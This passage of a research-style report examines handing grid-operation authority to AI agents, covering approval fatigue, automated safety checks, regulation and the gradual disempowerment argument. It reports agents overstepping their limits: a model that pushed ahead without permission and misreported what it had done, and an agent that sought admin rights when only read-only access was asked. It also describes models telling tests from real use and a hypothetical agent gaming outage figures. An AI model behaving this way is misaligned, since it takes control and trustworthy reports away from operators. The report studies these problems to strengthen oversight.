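| Standing approval | Send any order of an agreed type | Read the log and step in | The agent still has to ask about other types |

The transformer software went through similar stages, but a manager had to approve most of them. With an agent, the last step may be a checkbox labelled "don't ask again", and the person interrupted by the prompts may be the one who can tick it.

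Standing approval also covers actions that nobody has seen yet. An operator might let an agent message crews freely after reading twenty messages about gate codes and arrival times, but the same permission would cover a message telling a crew to isolate a line at a different switch.

### Language models in grid operation

Most work on language models for control rooms still consists of prototypes and proposals. eGridGPT, a project from the American laboratory where Kroposki works, connects a language model to a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) so that operators can see simulations alongside the model's recommendations. For *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) interviewed people from grid operators, utilities and software suppliers, and concluded that the technology would need rigorous testing and human oversight. They also propose a team of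 agents to help adjust customers' demand.

Kroposki suggests using eGridGPT to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes. An engineer spending one minute on each result would need almost 17 hours to review them, so in practice people would see only what the software selected. The slides describe "fully automated" coordination of the language model and the digital twin as the next step, and list automation in emergencies among the functions of future control rooms. The slides include no results from operators using the tool on a live grid.

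According to Kroposki, cybersecurity rules currently do not allow cloud services for this work, so the laboratory wants a model that can run on a utility's own computers, or even on a laptop. Most evidence about agents comes from large commercial models that run in the cloud. An agent in a control room might therefore be much weaker than the ones researchers have studied.

*Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, a flyer from PNNL, the laboratory that tested ACAT, advertises help for utilities in choosing levels of automation for agents and calibrating operators' trust in them. It reports no findings. The Xiong'an trial, where a person must confirm each instruction, may be the closest public example of an agent acting on a grid.

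### How programmers handle approval prompts

Programmers already use agents every day, and the companies that sell these agents have counted how often users approve their actions. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, which also makes coding agents. Both companies benefit if customers agree to be asked less often, but their accounts fit the older research on complacency.

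In a study of its users published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40% (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

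The study can't show how much of this change came from trust. Anthropic points out that some users were adjusting a cautious default setting to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent's independence may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users more permissive as a group even if nobody changed their mind.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People may read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

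Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its automated check, a separate model that blocks risky actions. Its totals imply these results:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
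|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers rejected six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

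This is strong evidence that a long series of prompts is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence that people can't review an agent's work. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had already clicked through many harmless requests. They might have done much better with two prompts a day. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most users in August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

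The percentages could be quite different in a grid control room. A programmer who notices a bad edit can usually restore the old file, but if an agent opens the wrong breaker, a town may already have lost power by the time an operator interrupts it. Grid operators also have training, written procedures and responsibility for the result. Even so, operators who face dozens of similar prompts per shift would probably read them less carefully as the shift went on.

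### When an agent goes beyond its task

The programmers gave their agents more freedom because the prompts were tiresome, which can happen even if an agent isn't seeking more freedom. There is also some evidence of agents exceeding their permissions without anyone choosing to widen them.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in this respect, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had or hadn't done.

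The two faults would be worse together in a control room. An operator who finds a breaker unexpectedly open might ask the agent whether it opened the breaker, and a false answer could send a crew looking for a mechanical problem. The utility would need a record from the breaker or the control system instead of the agent.

OpenAI had found an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. A utility therefore can't assume that each update will respect its limits at least as well as the last. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

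Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt. Anthropic chose this example to show that the check works, so we can't infer from it how often agents try to grant more access than requested.

None of these reports describes an agent trying to keep extra access after finishing its task. The simplest explanation for the billing case is that the administrative role would have let the agent complete the task. Such an agent could still do great damage to a utility. These cases are evidence that agents can be careless about limits, but only weak evidence that they seek lasting control.

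A request for wider permission can fall between the two kinds of widening. If an agent reports that it couldn't finish a job because it lacked access to the switching records, it has prompted any change that follows, but a person still decides whether to make it. The utility can compare the access the agent requests with what the job requires, which may be one day's access to one substation's records rather than permanent access to every substation's.

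### When each agent leaves safety to the others

A utility might try to limit the danger by dividing the work among several agents, each with narrow permissions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this can create a different problem. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents. The instructions set a target of catching 95% of cases but a budget too small to meet it, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

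Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, about 3 points. A utility that tested a team of agents on maintenance planning would therefore learn little about how the team would behave in switching.

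The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it when they did. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours:

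(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

That 84% is an estimate of how much of the gap the behaviours explain, and it doesn't prove that they caused it. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and another AI model, which had access to each run's outcome, identified them from transcripts. The link was also weaker in the news task, and every model came from Anthropic.

In one sense the agents behaved well, because they kept to their assigned jobs. Suppose one agent at a utility forecasts ice on Thursday, another schedules line maintenance for that day, and a third writes the switching order. The third might notice the ice warning but treat the date as somebody else's decision. Each agent would have stayed within its permissions, but the grid would have a line out of service during an ice storm.

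Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. But that agent needs the broad permissions that dividing up the work was meant to avoid. A utility could give the role to an engineer instead, if the engineer had time to follow what all the agents were doing.

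### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over society through many small handovers, without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and voters.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of the roles that give them influence.
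3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute, even if many people would rather they didn't.
4. Losing influence in one part of society will make it harder to keep elsewhere, until people can no longer reverse the process.

A utility currently depends on its staff. Operators can refuse an unsafe instruction, crews can stop work, and either group can tell a regulator or a newspaper what is happening. If agents plan the outages, write the orders and dispatch the generators, fewer people can object. Crews would probably keep their influence longer than planners, because a language model can't do their physical work.

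Competition puts less direct pressure on utilities than on most companies, because customers usually can't choose another set of wires. But a regulator might ask why one utility needs 40 planners when its neighbour manages with 10. Owners of power stations and batteries might also use agents that change their offers faster than a dispatcher can follow, which would force the control room to automate. Human influence over regulation could shrink too, if the regulator used AI to read filings that the utility's AI had written.

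Each of these changes could be sensible for the people who make it, so the argument doesn't depend on an agent taking extra permissions for itself. Evidence that people hand over authority for convenience supports part of the argument. But a programmer who stops reading permission prompts can start reading them again, so this evidence falls far short of showing a permanent loss of human influence.

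An obvious objection is that people might protest, organise or reverse course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the process worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it. A blackout blamed on an agent could well lead a regulator to ban agents from grid switching. But that response depends on a visible failure, and people might never react to a slow change in which neighbourhoods get repairs first.

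Regulators could also act before a failure. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the gradual disempowerment argument, points out that governments can regulate companies and that only a few companies and states lead in AI. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. This seems right for a utility that still has experienced staff. It is less reassuring once they have left, because the utility may need years to rebuild its ability to operate manually.

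Liability gives utilities another reason to be careful. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of claims over wildfires linked to its equipment. But liability can also push utilities towards automation, because if an agent has a better record than the operators, a lawyer may ask why an operator overruled it.

Utilities that keep people in charge could also provide some competition for automated ones. If they handled storms better than their automated neighbours, regulators would have a reason to reverse the handovers and trained people to learn from. But if they were only more expensive, the comparison would speed up the handovers. Having these utilities would also help less if all utilities relied on the same few experts in an emergency.

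*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether humans in general would lose influence. It argues that, without badly misaligned AI, power is more likely to become concentrated among the people who own or control the systems. At a utility, planners and operators might lose influence while executives and the agent's supplier gained it. The essay adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably served people's interests. Customers benefit when power is restored faster, and they may not care whether a person or an agent chose which switches to use.

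A reply, *Also very rough response*, argues that the people formally in charge probably wouldn't keep their power. Britain's government does many things in the King's name that the King doesn't decide. The reply predicts that AI systems will serve the interests of institutions, which may differ from those of the people nominally running them. For example, a utility might judge its agent by the official outage figures, which exclude interruptions of less than five minutes. The agent could improve those figures by subjecting thousands of customers to repeated short power cuts, and an executive who objected would have to argue against the utility's own measure of success.

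The argument is least convincing for failures that everyone can see, because a utility that repeatedly blacks out its city will soon face pressure from customers, courts and politicians. It is more plausible for decisions whose effects are slow or hard to trace, such as which lines to replace, how much reserve to pay for and whose power to restore last. An agent could gain most of the influence over those decisions while it was still only allowed to draft them.

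## Which safeguards keep people checking

A utility can try to make its operators check more carefully, or it can add protections that work even when nobody is checking. Improving checking often costs less at first, since it may need only a training session or a new screen layout, but the gains are usually narrow.

### Training on failures

Seeing a system fail does much more to keep people checking it than being told that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

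In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

| Error in the test | Only warned | Also trained on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The students who had only been warned caught up after one real miss. Training on failures therefore mainly lets operators experience their first miss in a simulator instead of the control room, which is valuable if that miss could black out a city.

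The training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Students who followed it had been looking at about half of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, while those who caught the error had been looking at 89%. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every relevant reading just beforehand.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn about the particular failure they have seen, so a utility would have to rehearse missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and bad switching plans separately. This adds little cost if operators already train on a simulator.

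The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That fits these results if "prevented" means "eliminated", since even the trained students made many errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

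An explanation can help an operator find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge reviews of beer and books or answer logic questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

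The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did no better. The AI's explanations were highlighted words in a review, and checking whether those words were enough to determine the right answer took about as much effort as reading the review.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people in which checking the AI's answer could be much easier than solving the problem. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

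In the largest mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong answers less often. Seeing the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, because they took so much work to follow. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results fit the cost-of-checking formula. Verifying a paragraph about why opening a coupler is safe may take an operator as long as solving the original problem, but reading a table of line loadings after the switch, calculated by the control room's own simulator, takes a few seconds.

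In one version of the maze, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. An AI that could mark its own errors this way could presumably avoid making them, but a separate simulator could do the marking, for example by colouring every power line that a proposed plan would overload.

Studies from 2026 suggest that better AI hasn't solved the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people trusted wrong answers more when they saw the model's written reasoning or a one-sided argument for the answer. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people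 judge it.

TenneT's GridOptions tool shows operators evidence for and against each plan. This design is promising, but when Bansal and colleagues explained the two most likely answers instead of just one, accuracy didn't significantly improve.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

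| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | One of the three delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

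People in the delayed groups rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

That trade could be poor for very reliable software. If the same effects applied to a system that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, people would make more than 250 extra mistakes on good recommendations for each error they avoided. The effects probably wouldn't be exactly the same, but a utility should count both kinds of mistake before it adopts such a rule.

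People rated the delayed designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 versus 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. A 30-second wait would take a quarter of the two minutes that PJM's dispatchers have for each review. Over 288 runs a day, it would add up to 2.4 hours.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's workload and worsen their performance. Deciding first therefore seems better suited to day-ahead planning than to responding to an overloaded line that will disconnect in ten minutes.

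### Showing confidence and limits

Accurate confidence scores could help operators decide which recommendations to check. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews gave poorly calibrated scores, so they corrected the scores using data the model hadn't trained on. A utility could do the same, but a correction based on mild winters might leave the software overconfident in an ice storm.

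It is also unclear how much the confidence scores help. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did well with them, but no group saw the AI's answer without a score, so the benefit may have come from the answer alone. In one version of Buçinca and colleagues' task, people saw the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and they did no better than with the plain explanation.

Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance seems to have only a small effect. Ventura and colleagues told some participants that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change an AI's assessment of a skin lesion, then asked them to judge the AI's assessments. The warning affected their ratings of individual cases but not their trust in the system as a whole. Differences in how the AI was introduced explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's case ratings matched its performance, while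 the set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31%.

### Test faults, rotation and drills

A utility can also plant mistakes to see whether operators catch them. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags and records whether the screener notices. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same idea.

By planting mistakes, a utility can estimate the share of errors that its checks catch, which is hard to measure any other way. Suppose a utility slips 30 bad recommendations into a year's work and planners reject 24 of them. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. If the planners also rejected 12 genuine errors that year, there were probably about 15, of which about 3 got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

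Planting wrong recommendations might also keep people alert. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that failures of an automated aid affected people more strongly than good experiences with it. A few planted mistakes might therefore offset months without errors, though too many could make operators distrust a good system. If a planner accepts a planted recommendation, the utility must block it before it reaches a crew.

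Some direct evidence supports rotating between manual and automatic work. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. Partway through, some of them did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. The experiment lasted a few hours, so it is better evidence about attention than about preserving skills over years.

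A control room could hand one region back to its operators for an hour on a quiet day to see whether they can still do the job. This might make dispatch slightly more expensive, and the test would have to stop if the grid came under strain.

The case for emergency drills rests mostly on practical advice rather than measured effects. A utility can use a drill to find out how many instructions its staff can send by telephone in an hour and whether the on-call engineer can reach the site in time. NATS learned both kinds of fact during a real failure. A drill held in calm conditions will still make the fallback look better than it is, because staff know the drill is coming and nothing else has gone wrong.

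### Protections that don't depend on attention

An independent simulation can test every proposal before anyone acts on it, without requiring an operator to stay alert. Koster and colleagues propose a version of this for TenneT's control room. After an unexpected outage, the operator would limit the AI's search to the affected region and give it less than five minutes. The software would then test its options against the loss of a second component. The researchers developed the design with operators but haven't yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

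An AI model used as a checker may defer to the system it checks. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had made false. When a note wrongly listed a missing protection as present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did much less harm because the models looked for the supposed problem.

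Changing the instructions didn't reliably fix this. Having models verify each note in a separate step before the audit raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A utility using one AI to check another should therefore give the checker the breaker readings rather than the first system's report that the breaker is closed.

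Hard limits restrict what software can do even when every check has failed. A limit on each action isn't enough if the software can repeat the action, as MCAS could. Suppose restoration software is allowed to disconnect at most 20 megawatts of customer load at a time. If it can do this ten times an hour and nobody notices for an hour, it could disconnect 200 megawatts. The utility would need a second limit on the total, such as requiring an operator to authorise anything beyond 40 megawatts. Limits also block some good actions, a drawback Google accepted with its cooling AI.

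Automatic reversion returns a system to a more restricted mode when conditions differ from those in which it has worked reliably. For example, restoration software might go back to only giving advice when a tenth of its sensors stop reporting. But this is most likely to happen in a storm. If one operator then has to handle 40 faults and needs five minutes for each, the last customers will wait more than three hours for a decision.

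The system should therefore revert to a mode that can operate without immediate help, as Google's cooling AI did. Restoration software could keep isolating damaged sections by fixed rules and leave only the reconnections to the operator. It could also warn the control room when 5% of its sensors had failed, so that more staff could arrive before it reverted.

### A gate for a wider remit

Limits erode if managers can relax them whenever the software seems to be doing well. A utility can prevent this by deciding what evidence it will require before it sees any results. Consider the transformer software at the point where it schedules jobs and its owner wants it to send work orders directly to crews. The utility could set these terms in advance:

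| Term | What the utility decides before the trial |
|---|---|
| New remit | Work orders for oil tests and fan repairs, except on storm days or when a job requires switching |
| Trial | The software drafts 2,400 orders, and planners still approve each one |
| Measure | Serious errors, such as the wrong transformer or a missing safety step |
| Judges | Two engineers who check each draft against site records without seeing the planner's decision |
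| Threshold | No more than one serious error |
| Who can refuse | The control room manager or the head of the field crews, each acting alone |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or the next major software update if that comes sooner |

The most important part of the trial is its measure, which is engineers' judgment of the orders themselves rather than how often planners accept them. If these jobs make up half of the software's 40 daily recommendations, the trial takes about six months. Engineers need 800 hours to judge the drafts at ten minutes each.

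A threshold of zero errors would reject a lot of good software. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, software with a serious error rate of 0.2% has only about a 5% chance of passing under either that threshold or the rule above. The next table compares the two.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing with no errors in 1,500 | Chance of passing with at most one in 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
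| 0.01% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 47% | 66% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 5% |

The longer trial is more likely to pass good software but no more likely to pass bad software. The utility must also count failed attempts. If it reran the trial until the software passed, software with a 0.2% error rate would have about a 23% chance of passing within five tries.

A system that passes its test should be eligible for a wider remit but should not receive it automatically. The head of the field crews might know that the tablets lose their signal in half the district, which an error count would not show. The project manager and the software supplier should not be able to overrule a refusal, because both benefit from a launch.

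When the expiry date arrives, the software goes back to drafting orders unless someone makes the case for renewing its authority, so a manager no longer has to make the case for taking that authority away. This works only if the utility still has enough planners to approve the drafts, so whoever reviews the renewal should also check how many planners it has.

The same gate would be far too weak for opening breakers. To automate that, the utility would have to rely on simulation and a provable limit on the software's actions.

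### When people and AI do worse together

All of this effort assumes that a person adds something to the decision, which isn't always true. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' g, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

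g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The average effect size was −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people working with AI would score about 2.3 points lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. People with AI still did much better than people without it.

Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but adding a person hurt when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With the same set-up for spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

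Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across these experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an approval step.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance by itself, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the experiments that provided them may have differed in other ways.

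These averages don't justify removing the operator from every decision that software makes better on average. Most of the experiments measured ordinary accuracy or quality, but a control room may keep an operator mainly to catch one catastrophic error among thousands of good recommendations. An operator who catches that error could be worth keeping even if they slightly lower average accuracy. The utility would need evidence that operators do catch such errors, such as results from tests with planted faults.

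Dividing the work may be better than having a person repeat the AI's decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only an association. The 2024 review found three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. On the grid, software could calculate power flows and simulate each component failing on its own, while the operator supplied information the software lacks, such as a hospital's backup generator being out of service.

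## What regulators require as systems gain authority

Utilities mostly adopt such safeguards by choice. Regulators could require them, but a rule does little to control a gradual handover unless it applies to small steps. If the transformer utility lowered its software's threshold for scheduling jobs automatically, no rule written for AI would clearly apply, though some older rules for grid protection schemes and nuclear plants cover changes about as small.

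### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act includes in this category AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. The Act also binds providers based outside the EU if they sell there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

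In December 2026, no control room yet had to meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The whole Act will take effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. European utilities that use AI must already support their staff's "AI literacy", but the amendment softened this duty too, and they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

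The amendment also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the purpose, and the preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. It is unclear whether dispatch software sold to cut costs would qualify, because it has no safety purpose in this sense, but a bad dispatch could overload a line and black out a hospital.

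The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to settle such questions but are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the infrastructure entry applies only if the government has designated the utility as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same software at an undesignated utility would not be covered.

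The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, including these for electricity:

| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Finding anomalies in grid data, for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warning the control room of a coming outage, so that an operator can switch load | Not high-risk |
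| Forecasting imbalances, where errors could affect grid stability | Not high-risk |
| Protecting sites with cameras and radar | High-risk |

The first two uses are hard to tell apart, and a supplier could probably describe one product either way.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission argues that the system is only one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself, and causes no outage if it gives a false warning. But a system can fail to warn, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. A warning system may also be one precaution among several when a utility installs it, and become the main one after operators have relied on it for five years.

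### When a wider remit would trigger the Act

The transformer software would probably keep the same classification through most of its growth in authority. The Commission's draft treats predictive maintenance of gas pipelines as outside the high-risk class because separate safety systems continue to work. By that reasoning, software that flags faults or ranks jobs is not high-risk either. Letting the software schedule jobs or issue work orders takes authority from planners but doesn't change the software's purpose. This classification is open to some dispute, because McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if left unaddressed.

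The case for high-risk status is much stronger once the software opens breakers, because a mistake could then endanger people directly. If the utility made that change itself, it could legally become the provider, because Article 25 assigns the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule is the Act's most useful trigger for a gradual handover, but it would apply only at the last of the six steps.

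Another trigger, "substantial modification", applies to systems that are already high-risk. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then reassess the system, though for grid software it normally does this itself. If the original assessment covered both a manual and an automatic mode, a utility that switched from manual to automatic might not be making a substantial modification, even though it had removed the approval step.

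A system in service before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Suppose a utility installs a high-risk system before that date and raises its limit on automatic switching from 20 to 40 megawatts in 2029. The utility could argue that the system is still exempt because only a setting changed, not the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

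The draft guidelines close some loopholes. A supplier can't market an assistant for every control room task and then exclude high-risk uses with one line in its terms of service. It also can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk job among several agents, because the Commission would treat them as a single system, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. But the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Restoration software that follows rules written entirely by engineers may fall outside it, no matter how much switching it is allowed to do.

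### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But awareness seems a weak remedy, since a reminder didn't stop pilots from acting on the false fire warning.

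Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that overseers must catch. An operator who has to approve 40 switching proposals an hour can spend an average of at most 90 seconds on each, even with no other duties. That operator could be well trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button within reach, and still miss most of the bad proposals.

A strict regulator could object to that arrangement, because the article requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. On that reading, a utility that gave a high-risk system more autonomy would also have to strengthen its oversight of that system. Nobody can know how regulators will apply the article until the duty takes effect.

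### Advice from security agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Other agencies from the United States and five more countries co-published it. The guidance is non-binding advice for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies' guidance is more direct than the EU Act about several dangers on the grid. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI misses. They advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

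The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a process goes back to running without AI, for example when the AI's performance drops too far, but they leave the numbers to each utility. A utility that followed this advice would have to decide in advance how poor a forecast could get before operators stopped using it, which is harder to evade than a general promise to monitor performance. The agencies also want logs to identify an AI system separately from any human user. If an agent worked through an engineer's account, investigators couldn't tell which of the two had opened a breaker.

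Their worked example is less demanding. A fictional company buys AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and counts the project as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. The agencies name premature replacement as the main risk, but none of the three measures would show how many replaced parts were still sound.

No specific step triggers the guidance. A company that follows it closely would reconsider before letting software act without approval, but it couldn't determine from "limit active control" whether going from 20 to 40 megawatts is too much.

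### New York's inventory

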